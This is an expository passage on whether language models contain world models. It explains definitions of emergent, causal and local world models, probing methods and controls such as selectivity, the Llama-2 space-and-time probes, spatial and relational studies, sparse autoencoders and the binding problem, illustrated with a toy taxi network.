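A world model is *emergent* if no function as simple as g can read M from the output Y. If the network's task were to name the junction, nobody should be surprised to find the junction inside it. The taxi network only has to predict "fee" or "free", and neither word distinguishes between the two junctions it covers. (The term has nothing to do with abilities that appear suddenly during training.)

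Neither condition guarantees that the network uses the model. The junction could be encoded in one part of Z while the later layers use only another part. A model is *causally complete* if it fully determines the output, so that some function φ₂ satisfies φ₂(g(z)) = f₂(z). The junction fully determines the fee, so the taxi network could meet this condition. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a causally complete model in ChatGPT, and they define a weaker condition for such cases. A model is *causal* if it determines some aspect of the output that varies, such as its tone, even if other things affect the exact words.

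Finally, a model is *local* if it works only for some states of the world. The taxi network's model might work for logs of one taxi but not for logs of two. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most anyone can find in general-purpose systems. An investigator who finds one still has to say which states it doesn't work for.

### A single neuron passes

Li and colleagues' example shows how little their definition requires. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons was an excellent indicator of whether a review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative continuations when the researchers held that neuron at 0 and positive ones when they held it at 1.

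| Part of the diagram | Taxi network | Sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| World W | The town and its taxi | Reviewers and their feelings |
| Observation α | Writing the log | Writing and collecting reviews |
| Input X | The log | The text of a review |
| Activations Z | Residual stream after one layer | The activations of all neurons |
| Reader g | A linear function | The value of one neuron |
| Model M | The current junction | The writer's sentiment |
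| Modelling function φ | Looking where the taxi is | A person labelling the review |
| Output Y | "Fee" or "free" | The next character |
| Aspect that M determines | All of it | Whether the continuation sounds positive |

By this definition the neuron is a causal world model, though an incomplete one, because sentiment alone does not determine the next character. By the standards of cognitive science it looks like a detector. Its values are ordered from negative to positive, but that doesn't make it more than a detector, since the positions of a spring scale are ordered too. Li and colleagues deliberately set a low bar. They wanted a "minimal interesting" definition, call their criteria relatively weak, and leave actions and their results to future work.

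Because of this omission, the taxi network could pass every condition yet contain no streets or moves. There are 32 logs with exactly three moves (four starting points times eight sequences of moves). The network could store the final junction for each log and then look up whether that junction has a fee. A simple reader could find the junction in the network's activations but not in the log or the output, and the junction would completely determine the output.

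A network that tracks the taxi move by move would respond to an intervention differently from the 32-entry table. Suppose the taxi is at A after two moves, and an investigator changes the network's representation of the taxi's position to B just before it processes a final "on". The network should then place the taxi at C, because "on" leads from B to C. The investigator can't make the same change to the table, because it has no entry for the position after two moves.

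Other definitions, such as LeCun's and the one in *Agentic World Modeling*, require a world model to include transitions. Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul require it to represent relations and processes as well as things. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) distinguishes a *predictor*, which estimates what is likely to happen next, from a *representation*, which turns raw observations into usable variables, and a *causal model*, which contains mechanisms that one can change to see the effects. Li and colleagues define a kind of representation, so a critic who replies that a language model has no causal model may be right without contradicting them.

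### Recovering the right variables

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, ask under what conditions training would produce a world model at all. They assume that hidden variables z generate the data x through an invertible function. A network learns the world model if its internal representation Φ recovers those variables up to some simple change T, such as putting them in a different order:

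Φ(x) = T(z)

Data alone cannot show which variables are the real ones. Suppose A and B are on the north side of the town, C and D are on the south side, and B and C are to the east. Two variables, each equal to +1 or −1, then describe the taxi's position. The variable n gives north or south, and e gives east or west. Their product, n × e, gives which of the town's two diagonals the taxi is on. The pair n and n × e therefore describes the position as well as n and e do, and the logs cannot show which pair is correct.

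Zhang and colleagues break the tie by assuming that networks prefer simple solutions. They measure the complexity of a function by its *degree*, the largest number of variables it has to multiply together:

| Question about the taxi | Degree using n and e | Degree using n and n × e |
|---|---|---|
| North or south? | 1 | 1 |
| East or west? | 1 | 2 |
| Which diagonal? | 2 | 1 |

If training asks all three questions equally often, neither description is simpler. If it asks about east and west more often than about diagonals, the description using n and e is simpler. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that when the training tasks favour simple functions of the true variables even slightly, the least complex solution recovers those variables, though it may reorder them or flip their signs. This requires many tasks, because for any single task a direct solution is never more complex than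 one that goes through the hidden variables. Zhang and colleagues treat next-token prediction as a great many tasks at once, so the theorem might apply to language models.

The proof also assumes that a few training tasks have a hidden variable as their answer, though these tasks can be very rare, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the assumption is often unnecessary. A more important limit for the dispute about feature inventories is that the definition assumes no structure among the hidden variables. A network that recovered n and e would represent the taxi's location. An outside observer could notice that streets join junctions that differ in only one of the two variables, but the network need not represent that fact. The theorem therefore gives conditions for learning the right features, but those features may still be only an inventory.

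### The octopus and the colour words

These definitions let the investigator choose W. For a language model, the candidates always include the things the text describes and the text itself.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the difference with a thought experiment in 2020. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then breaks the cable and answers one of the islanders in the other's place. Its small talk is convincing, but it has never come across a coconut and cannot connect the signal "coconut" to one. When the islander invents a catapult and describes it, the octopus has no relevant patterns to draw on. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what the language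 is about.

One reply is that the octopus's internal states might represent things on the islands without any direct contact, if those states are related to one another in the same way as the things are. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, takes this reply seriously but argues that finding such a match does not establish that the states represent those things.

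Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave prompts containing colour words to three language models trained on text, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They compared the relations among the resulting activations with the relations among the colours in CIELAB, a system that places each colour in a three-dimensional space based on how people see it. The match was modest but statistically significant. Words for similar colours, such as two shades of blue, tended to produce similar activations.

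But people also use the words for similar colours in similar ways. "Turquoise" and "navy" may appear in the same kinds of sentence, near the same words. The models could have learned only this pattern of usage, and their activations would still match the colours.

Recent work on places makes this rival hard to dismiss. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes to read the coordinates of places from Llama-2's activations. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with *static word vectors*, fixed lists of numbers that summarise which words tend to occur near a given word. No network processes the place names. These vectors accounted for 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in the coordinates, compared with 88 to 91 per cent for Llama-2. Some of the clues were indirect, such as names of places further east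 having vectors closer to those of British spellings like "learnt" and "organising".

Giving each place its own vector, based on its Wikipedia article, raised the figure to 79 per cent. The language model was still far more precise, with half of its guesses falling within about 760 kilometres of the right spot, compared with 2,450 kilometres for the article vectors. The comparison shows that word usage alone can supply much of what a probe finds, so the evidence for a map has to come from what word usage can't supply. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack a map.

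### When the capital moves

Williams divides the problem into two questions. The *causal sensitivity* question, which is the criterion of use, is whether later processing responds to the relations among the internal states. Williams cites Jack Merullo and colleagues (2024) as evidence that it sometimes does. They found that some language models name a country's capital by adding a particular list of numbers to their activations. Adding the list from the Poland–Warsaw case to the activations for China pushed the model towards "Beijing". This worked across many countries, though it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

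The *success relevance* question is which external structure explains why the system does well. Distances among the activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain used the distances among its activity patterns, the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches flies.

The answer to the second question depends on what counts as success. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and the news spreads slowly. Most people still write that the capital is Warsaw, and so does a language model that nobody has retrained. The model has failed if its task is to name the capital, which depends on matching the facts about Poland, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, which depends on matching the text about Poland.

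Williams determines a system's task from its history, as Nicholas Shea does for animals. A frog's habit of snapping persisted because it brought in food, so a snap succeeds when it catches food. Similarly, *pretraining*, the first stage of a language model's training, sets the task of predicting text, whether or not the text is true. Many chatbots then go through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare answers and training favours the kind they prefer. If the raters reject an answer because it is false, then whether answers are true has helped to shape the model, and naming the real capital becomes part of its task.

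The contrast is imperfect because feedback ties a model to the facts only through what raters believe. Raters who had not heard the news from Poland would also prefer "Warsaw". Williams also accepts that the task does not determine the mechanism. A purely pretrained model might store the true capitals because they help it predict text. To imitate someone with poor geography, it could start from the right answer and then distort it.

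Williams therefore proposes an experiment on cases where fact and usage diverge. The word "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the name of the capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit the true pattern of capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the pattern of usage, and see which change improves performance at the model's own task. Yida Chen and colleagues (2023) ran something close to half of this experiment. They pushed the activations for a city away from its true coordinates, and two pretrained models became worse at naming its country. But they did not test the pattern of usage, and they scored the answers against the facts, which by Williams's argument is the wrong standard for models that have only been pretrained.

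### Do language models represent anything?

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think the octopus argument requires too direct a link with the world. Cats cause text about cats, and that text causes a model's activations, so a causal chain connects cats to the activations. A capable enough octopus could also form hypotheses about what was producing the signals, as scientists do about things too small to see. Like Sutskever, they add that representing the world could help a model predict text, so training might select for it.

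This answers the claim that text alone *cannot* produce a world model, but it does not show that text alone has produced one. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves find it unclear whether the octopus represents the catapult, and they say there is little direct evidence that language models form such hypotheses. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar position by requiring both an informational link to the world, which may be long and indirect, and a suitable history of selection. They think feedback training can provide that history, and that pretraining alone may do so in limited domains.

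Cojocariu (2026) raises a more radical doubt in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, arguing that every attempt to specify how a system connects to the world only produces another description in language. If that is right, no experiment on a language model could settle the question, so the objection gives an investigator nothing to test.

Yetman defends a narrower claim against the view that language models are giant look-up tables, and stays neutral on whether the models represent the world or only text. Yetman relies partly on an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022), who gave a GPT model sixty examples pairing numerical colour codes with colour names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. They also rotated the whole colour space, which gave every name a new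 code but preserved the relations among the colours. The model could hardly have memorised these pairs, yet it scored 36 per cent. With randomly shuffled pairs, it scored 13 per cent.

The result is good evidence that the model wasn't relying on a table of memorised pairs, and it suggests that the model used relations among colours. It cannot show whether the model got those relations from colours themselves or from how people write about colours, and Yetman doesn't claim that it can.

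Defenders of the look-up view can fall back on Kambhampati's approximate retrieval, in which a system sorts a new input into a bucket of similar ones and returns a similar answer. Yetman replies that the buckets are representations of features of the input. Even if that is so, a collection of features would provide such buckets, so one can accept Yetman's argument for representation and still doubt that the model has a world model.

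Yetman also objects to tying representation to success, because a driver with a perfect map of Toronto will still get lost if she holds the compass backwards. Similarly, a test of success dependence can miss a world model that the rest of the network misuses. Making that world model more accurate may not help, and might even make the failures more consistent.

### Five rivals to exclude

A positive result supports the claim of a world model only if it would have been unlikely without one. Five other explanations could produce the same result, and the taxi network illustrates each of them:

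| Rival explanation | How it could mislead in the taxi network | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | With thousands of activations to choose from, some linear reader happens to fit the junctions | The reader works on new logs, and a similar reader fails on an untrained network |
| Structure already in the input | The driver writes down the junction after each move | An equally simple reader fails on the log itself |
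| Structure forced by the output | The network's task is to name the junction | An equally simple reader cannot recover the junction from the output |
| Text statistics | Most taxis that start at A end at B, so the word "A" is enough for a good guess | The reader is also right about the rare trips that end elsewhere |
| Stored rules | The network has memorised the 32 three-move logs | It handles longer logs, and a change of position halfway through has the effect that the streets dictate |

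The first three have fairly direct checks. Text statistics are harder to rule out, because usage follows the facts so closely that an investigator has to search for cases where the two differ. A richer summary of usage might account for those cases too.

Stored rules pose another difficulty because, as Beckmann and Queloz argue, crude mechanisms can exist alongside a genuine model. Goldstein and Levinstein note a suggestion that a network trained on the board game Othello represents the board but chooses its moves with thousands of separate rules. Li and colleagues accept that in such a case the world model explains only part of what the network does.

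## Reading states and relations out of activations

To find out whether the taxi network tracks the junction, an investigator has to read the junction from the network's activations, usually with a probe. Probes are easy to fit and often succeed, so most of the work is finding out why they succeeded.

### Fitting a probe

1. Run the network on many logs and save its activations, always at the same layer and at the latest move.
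2. Label each log with the true junction, which a separate program can work out from the moves.
3. Divide the logs into a training set and a test set, and keep whole regions of the domain out of the training set.
4. Fit a linear probe to the training set, and choose the layer and any settings without looking at the test set.
5. Score the probe on the test set, then repeat the procedure with controls.

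If the activations are the numbers z₁, z₂ and so on, a linear probe multiplies each by a weight and adds a constant:

ŷ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

To read whether the taxi is in the east or the west of the town, the investigator sets y to +1 for logs that end at B or C and to −1 for logs that end at A or D. A common method, *ridge regression*, then picks the weights that make this total as small as possible:

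sum of (y − ŷ)² + λ × sum of w²

The first term measures the probe's errors. The second penalises large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training logs. λ sets the strength of this penalty. To read a category, such as a part of speech, a probe computes a score for each category and picks the one with the highest score.

Investigators often don't do step 3 carefully enough. If they divide the logs at random, every junction appears in both the training and test sets, and the test shows only that the probe can handle new logs about familiar junctions. Splitting related items between the sets can also leak information. Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* probed the release dates of songs, films and books, and kept all works by the same creator on one side of the split.

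### What the controls rule out

A probe with thousands of weights can succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred. ELMo has no way of knowing these labels, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them word by word. The gap between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

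selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

A linear probe's selectivity, meaning its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on meaningless ones, was 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 percentage points. For a small neural network with one hidden layer, it was 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5. The neural network was a tenth of a point more accurate on the real labels, but it could also memorise the meaningless labels well enough to score nearly as high on them. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy.

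Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to recognise there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for always giving a word the same label, whereas in real language a word like *love* can be a noun or a verb. It argues that this makes the control task fairly trivial, and that a pure memoriser would do best on it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model itself. The probe scored 74.5 per cent on random labels, which made it look like the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.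 Low selectivity is best treated as a warning about the probe.

A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), goes further and takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the property, but high selectivity is not enough to show that the network worked the property out. Suppose an investigator assigns random coordinates to thousands of towns as a control and tests the probe on towns it has not seen. Nothing the probe learns from random coordinates applies to new towns, so its control score will be near zero. The probe will then look highly selective if the activations contain any real information about location, even if that information comes from the spelling of the names.

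Two further controls deal with this. One is to fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the network, whose random weights scramble the input but preserve its information. If the probe does equally well on this copy, training did not produce the result. The other is to fit the probe to the raw input, or to vectors that record which words occur together. If the probe succeeds on either, the information was available before the network processed the input.

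Comparing a probe trained on the activations with one trained on the input can be unfair, because the activations may contain far more numbers, which gives their probe more weights. Li and colleagues suggest passing the input through a random function whose output is as large as the activations. If a probe fails on that output but succeeds on the real activations, the network has probably done some useful computation.

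### Four switches or one map

A probe can pass all these controls and still leave open how the states relate to one another. Here are two ways in which a trained taxi network might store the junction:

| Junction | Square layout | Switch layout |
|---|---|---|
| A (north-west) | (3, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| B (north-east) | (3, 3) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| C (south-east) | (1, 3) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| D (south-west) | (1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

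The switch layout is a set of four detectors. If the training set includes all four junctions, linear probes can perfectly recover whether a junction is north or south and east or west from both layouts, and a separate probe for each junction works perfectly on the switch layout. Finding a separate successful probe for every state therefore doesn't rule out a set of detectors, no matter how many probes there are or how accurate they are.

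The two layouts can be distinguished by leaving out a junction, for example by fitting the probes only to logs that end at A, B or C. In the square layout, those three points determine the probes completely. z₁ − 2 gives +1 for north and −1 for south, and z₂ − 2 gives +1 for east and −1 for west. For D, the probes give −1 and −1, which is correctly the south-west corner. In the switch layout, the fourth number was zero in all the logs used for fitting, so the probes have no weight on it. With equally many logs for each junction and a very small penalty, both probes give +1/3 for D, the average of the three junctions they were fitted to. They therefore place the taxi slightly north-east of the town's centre when it is in the south-west corner.

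*Representational similarity analysis* compares the relations without training anything. For every pair of states, the investigator measures the distance between their activations and the distance between the states in the domain, then correlates the two lists. In the town, neighbouring junctions are one street apart and opposite ones are two. In the square layout, the corresponding activation distances are 2 and 2.83, so the correlation is perfect. In the switch layout, every pair is 1.41 apart, so the distances do not reflect the streets. Williams lists this method among the main ways of finding structural matches in language models. Because a distance is the same in both directions, the method cannot show that "on" leads from A to B rather than from B to A.

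For that, the investigator can fit a rule that predicts the next activations from the current ones and the move. Writing n for north or south and e for east or west, the rule for "on" in the square layout is:

new n = −(old e), new e = old n

Three moves, A to B, B to C and C to D, are enough to fit the rule. Applied to D, where n and e are both −1, it gives n = +1 and e = −1, which is A. In the switch layout, the same three moves contain no information about where "on" leads from D. As a control, the investigator should fit rules that use only the move or only the current position, since neither alone determines the next junction.

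If a probe of the activations succeeds on states, pairs and moves it was not fitted on, and equally simple probes of the input fail on them, separate detectors would not produce that result. This is good evidence for relational match, but not good evidence that the model uses the relations.

### A map of the world in Llama-2

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract a literal map of the world from a language model. They ran news headlines and the names of places, people and works through Meta's Llama-2 models, and saved the residual stream at the last token of each. They fitted ridge probes at every layer to predict latitude and longitude, or a date.

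They scored the probes with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect score is 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Because an error of 500 kilometres matters more on the American East Coast than in Siberia, they also calculated a *proximity error*, the share of items whose predicted positions lie closer to an item's true position than its own prediction does. Random guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for the largest model, with 70 billion parameters:

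| Data | Items | R² | Proximity error, familiar block | Proximity error, held-out block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 (country) |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 (state) |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 (borough) |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 (century) |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 (decade) |
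| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 (year) |

Probe scores rose over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Scores were higher for larger models, and nonlinear probes were barely better than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark described what they found as basic ingredients of a world model and said it was not a dynamic causal model.

They also saw how a set of detectors could produce such a map. Suppose Llama-2 has one signal for "in France", another for "in Japan" and so on, but no record of where these countries are. A latitude probe could put a weight of 46 on the France signal and 36 on the Japan signal, which would give every town the latitude of its country's centre. The geography would come entirely from the labels the investigators gave the probe.

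That is why they held out whole countries. Errors more than doubled but stayed far below what chance would produce, and the probe tended to place a missing country in the right direction relative to the others, though not in the right spot. They called this weak evidence for real coordinates, since signals for larger regions could have the same effect.

Barenholtz has since measured how well a place's country alone predicts its coordinates. Assigning each place the average position of the places in its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the 0.88 for the probe on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. A high R² on this data is therefore not evidence that a model represents location more finely than by country. Within countries, the probe's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions (0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude), though word vectors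 did much worse, at about 0.05.

When a whole continent was held out of the probes' training data, the scores for Llama-2, the smaller model Pythia and the word vectors were all negative, meaning that the predictions were worse than guessing the average position. This test is hard because a probe trained without the Americas has to extrapolate to longitudes far outside its training range. The language models did slightly better on held-out periods of history, where Llama-2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while the word vectors again scored below zero.

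The objection that word statistics already contain rough geography predates Llama-2. In 2009, Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative positions of cities from patterns of word use. In 2021, Liétard and colleagues found that three early language models predicted city coordinates no better than word vectors did. Li and colleagues therefore say that showing Llama-2 had *learned* its map, in their sense of the word, would take more work.

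Barenholtz's own data suggest that Llama-2 adds something beyond what word vectors contain. At the input, before any layer has processed the name, the probe scores about 0.5, the same as word vectors. Averaging the input vectors over all the tokens in a name barely helps, so most of the rise to 0.88 comes from processing in the layers. Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything that a linear function could predict from a place's country. A new probe on the remainder still ordered places within countries, with correlations of about 0.55 and 0.53. When Barenholtz also removed what word vectors could predict, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.39. So country detectors and simple word statistics don't fully explain the probe's results, although detectors for provinces and regions might explain the rest.

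*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) recovers times and places from a model's output vectors, without access to its internal layers. This makes the information easier to extract, but it cannot show how those layers organise it.

### Above, below, left and right

A model's training data contains a lot of text about a city like Lyon, so the model may associate the name with facts it has memorized. Researchers have therefore turned to small layouts described in the prompt, such as a cup and a table, where the model can't rely on memorized facts about where each object is.

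In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) fed sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six relations, to a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, even for objects absent from the probes' training data. This result alone is weak evidence of a world model, because each sentence names the relation.

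Their more interesting tests concern how the relations fit together. If the model has a spatial layout, the direction for "left" should be the opposite of the direction for "right", and adding "above" to "left" should give the direction for "above and left". They reduced the activations to the two or three directions along which the relations varied most. In the two-dimensional version, the sums came within 6 degrees of the actual directions on average. In the full activations, the sums were 67 degrees off, where 90 would mean no relation. "Left" and "right" were still within 15 degrees of being exact opposites there, but "in front" and "behind" were 84 degrees from being opposites.

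The geometry therefore describes only a small part of the activations, and a few vectors projected onto two dimensions can easily look more orderly than they are. An angle of 67 degrees is still much smaller than chance would produce in 3,072 dimensions. But one would expect some resemblance anyway, because the phrase "above and left" contains both words.

Tehenan and colleagues also added these directions to the activations just before the model answered a question about where an object was. The answer changed to the chosen relation in 74.3 per cent of 600 trials, including every trial for "above", "below" and "left" but only 5 per cent of those for "behind". Since they made the change at the last token and counted a success whenever the right word appeared, they may only have made the model more likely to output a word such as "above", without moving anything in an internal layout. The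 study did not test movement, so it provides no evidence about transitions.

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a more demanding study, found much less. It probed language models while they did relational reasoning and executed spatial programs, and the best R² was between 0.37 and 0.40. The spatial features it found for relations, orientation and coordinates overlapped little, whereas an animal's cognitive map is supposed to serve many kinds of spatial task. The study concludes that the models encode space only partly, and only when the wording and format of the task make the structure easy to access.

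Training can produce a much clearer layout. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025), a model trained on foraging walks through a grid arranged the grid's points along two axes that matched its rows and columns, and probes read the coordinates with an R² of about 0.93. Models trained on shortest paths had no such clear layout. In the foraging model's last layers, points clustered instead by which moves were possible from them. An investigator can therefore find a map in one layer and miss it in another.

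### Links instead of coordinates

All these studies look for positions in a space, but relations can take other forms. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 models short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", then asked about relations the text only implied, such as who Carol's grandmother was. Models with more than about ten billion parameters generally answered correctly, in family trees and in other settings such as age comparisons. They still did so when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so associations between names are unlikely to explain the result.

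To find out how the models stored the relations, the researchers processed a second text about Daisy, Eve and Fiona, and copied the activations for "Eve" over those for the first "Beth". If a model tags each person with facts about her, it should now treat Daisy as Eve's mother. Instead, the models behaved as if Eve had taken Beth's place in the family, with Alice as her mother and Carol as her daughter. The activations seem to combine a part for the name with a part for the role:

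activations ≈ name part + role part

If so, the change from one role to another should be the same whoever has the role. Qin and colleagues measured that change by putting one name in two roles and subtracting the activations. Applying it to other names made the models behave as if two people had swapped places. A separate detector for each fact, such as "Beth's mother is Alice", would not produce this result, because the change measured on one name carried over to other names.

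However, the models mainly stored the separate links, Alice to Beth and Beth to Carol, and combined them when a question required it, rather than working out the whole family tree in advance. System 2 similarly navigates the town using a list of four streets, with no stored routes. A probe for routes or coordinates could fail on such a system, so the low scores in studies of spatial reasoning may be partly due to probing for the wrong kind of structure. Before concluding that a model has no map, an investigator should also check whether it represents individual streets.

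## What a feature dictionary shows and what it leaves out

A probe finds only what a researcher has thought to label, and nobody could label everything a language model might represent. A feature dictionary avoids this problem because a second network learns the dictionary's entries from the model's activations without labels.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An Anthropic article in the Transformer Circuits Thread gives the reasoning behind the *sparse autoencoder*, the usual choice for this second network. If a network stores features as directions, and superposition lets it hold more features than it has dimensions, then each list of activations should be a sum of a few directions from a much larger set. Mathematicians already had methods for recovering such a set, called dictionary learning.

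The autoencoder's *encoder* takes in the activations x and computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

The weights wᵢ determine what entry i responds to, and the constant cᵢ sets a threshold below which its strength is zero. The *decoder* then tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the entries' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

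Each direction dᵢ has length 1, and b is a fixed starting point. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following total small over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, which is proportional to the total strength of the active entries. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild each activation from hundreds of entries, few of which would mean anything to a reader. Some later designs cap the number of active entries instead of using a penalty.

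A dictionary entry is therefore a trigger (wᵢ and cᵢ) paired with a direction (dᵢ). To label an entry, a person or another language model reads the passages where it is strongest and writes a short description. A careful investigator then checks whether the description predicts the entry's strength in new passages. The label describes what activates the entry, but not how later layers use it.

The rebuilt activations are also only an approximation. Lucius Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the residual stream at a single layer with the best autoencoder's output usually made a language model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Autoencoders have changed since then, but it is still worth asking what any given dictionary loses, because a relation missing from the dictionary may be in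 the part of the activations that it failed to rebuild.

Board games can be used to score a dictionary because the right features are known in advance. In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations of small language models that had learned chess and Othello from written records of games. They scored the resulting dictionaries in two ways. For *coverage*, they found the entry that best detects each fact about the board, such as "there is a black knight on f6", and averaged how well these entries did. For *board reconstruction*, they used the entries that almost never fire wrongly to rebuild the whole position. Both scores measure how well a dictionary lists what is on the squares, so a dictionary could get full marks on both without any record of how a knight moves.

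### The red cube and the blue ball

The feature "black knight on f6" combines a piece with a square. Chess has 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, so 768 such features cover every combination. Language has no such limit on combinations, which is a problem for any list of features.

Take the phrases "a red cube and a blue ball" and "a blue cube and a red ball", and a dictionary with entries for red, blue, cube and ball. Both phrases activate all four. If the network represents a phrase by adding up its features, the two phrases also get the same activations:

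red + cube + blue + ball = blue + cube + red + ball

Neither list shows what colour the cube is. An investigator can look up which word each feature fired on, but then she gets the pairing of colour and object from the text. The network needs its own representation of that pairing to answer a question about the cube's colour.

Cognitive scientists call this the *binding problem*. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) considered it the underlying reason neural networks generalised much worse than people. One of the symptoms they listed was the failure of the Breakout-playing network when researchers moved its paddle.

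A network could avoid this problem by having a separate feature for every pair, such as "red cube". McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, think this is unlikely because it would take too many features. With 20 colours and 1,000 kinds of object, a network would need 20,000 features for the pairs, compared with 1,020 if it represented colours and objects separately. It would also have to learn "red cube" from scratch, even after training on many red balls and blue cubes.

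Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found a cheaper solution in 2023. They gave Llama and Pythia models short texts about which person lived in which country. The activations for each person and for that person's country carried matching tags, which they called *binding IDs*. When they exchanged the tags, the models answered as if the two people had exchanged countries. For the cube and the ball, such tags would look like this:

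"red" ≈ red + tag 1, "cube" ≈ cube + tag 1, "blue" ≈ blue + tag 2, "ball" ≈ ball + tag 2

The role part that Qin and colleagues found in family trees does a similar job. But added tags work only while the words stay at separate token positions. If a later layer adds all four lists together, the total contains each colour and object once and each tag twice, so it is the same whichever colour went with which object. A network needs something other than addition to keep the pairing inside a single list of numbers.

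### Multiplying properties by positions

McCoy, Paul Smolensky and colleagues tested a proposal that Smolensky made decades ago. It divides a structure into *fillers*, which are its elements, and *roles*, which are their positions. In the example, the fillers are red and blue, and the roles are "colour of the cube" and "colour of the ball". Each filler has its own list of numbers, f, and each role has its own list, r. Multiplying every number in f by every number in r binds the filler to the role. This operation is the *tensor product*, written f ⊗ r.

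Let red be (1, 2), blue (3, 1), the cube's role (1, 1) and the ball's role (1, −1). The phrases now differ:

- Red cube, blue ball: (1, 1, 2, 2) + (3, −3, 1, −1) = (4, −2, 3, 1)
- Blue cube, red ball: (3, 3, 1, 1) + (1, −1, 2, −2) = (4, 2, 3, −1)

A linear step recovers the cube's colour by taking the dot product of each pair of numbers with the cube's role vector. The first phrase gives (4 − 2, 3 + 1) = (2, 4), which is twice the vector for red, and the second gives (6, 2), which is twice the vector for blue.

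Real networks have no reason to use such tidy numbers, so McCoy and colleagues allow a further linear transformation, with weights W and a constant b:

representation = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Their method, DISCOVER, checks whether a trained network's activations have this form:

1. Choose the fillers and a scheme of roles, such as each word's place in a list.
2. Fit the fillers, the roles, W and b so that the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's own activations.
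3. Put the formula's output in place of those activations, let the rest of the network run, and count how often it still gives the right answer.

The first tests used small networks that reversed lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. When each letter's role was its distance from both ends of the list, the formula could replace the network's encoding almost without error, scoring 99.98 per cent on the worst of ten networks. When every letter had the same role, which amounts to a plain list of features, the formula scored very poorly. But the plain list did fit networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, a task for which the original order is irrelevant. So the method can identify a plain list of features when the task needs nothing more.

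They next tested seven language models, using the activations at the full stop after a list or sentence. The formula again fitted well. However, they read those activations with a separate network trained for the purpose, so this part of the study shows only that the structure can be decoded.

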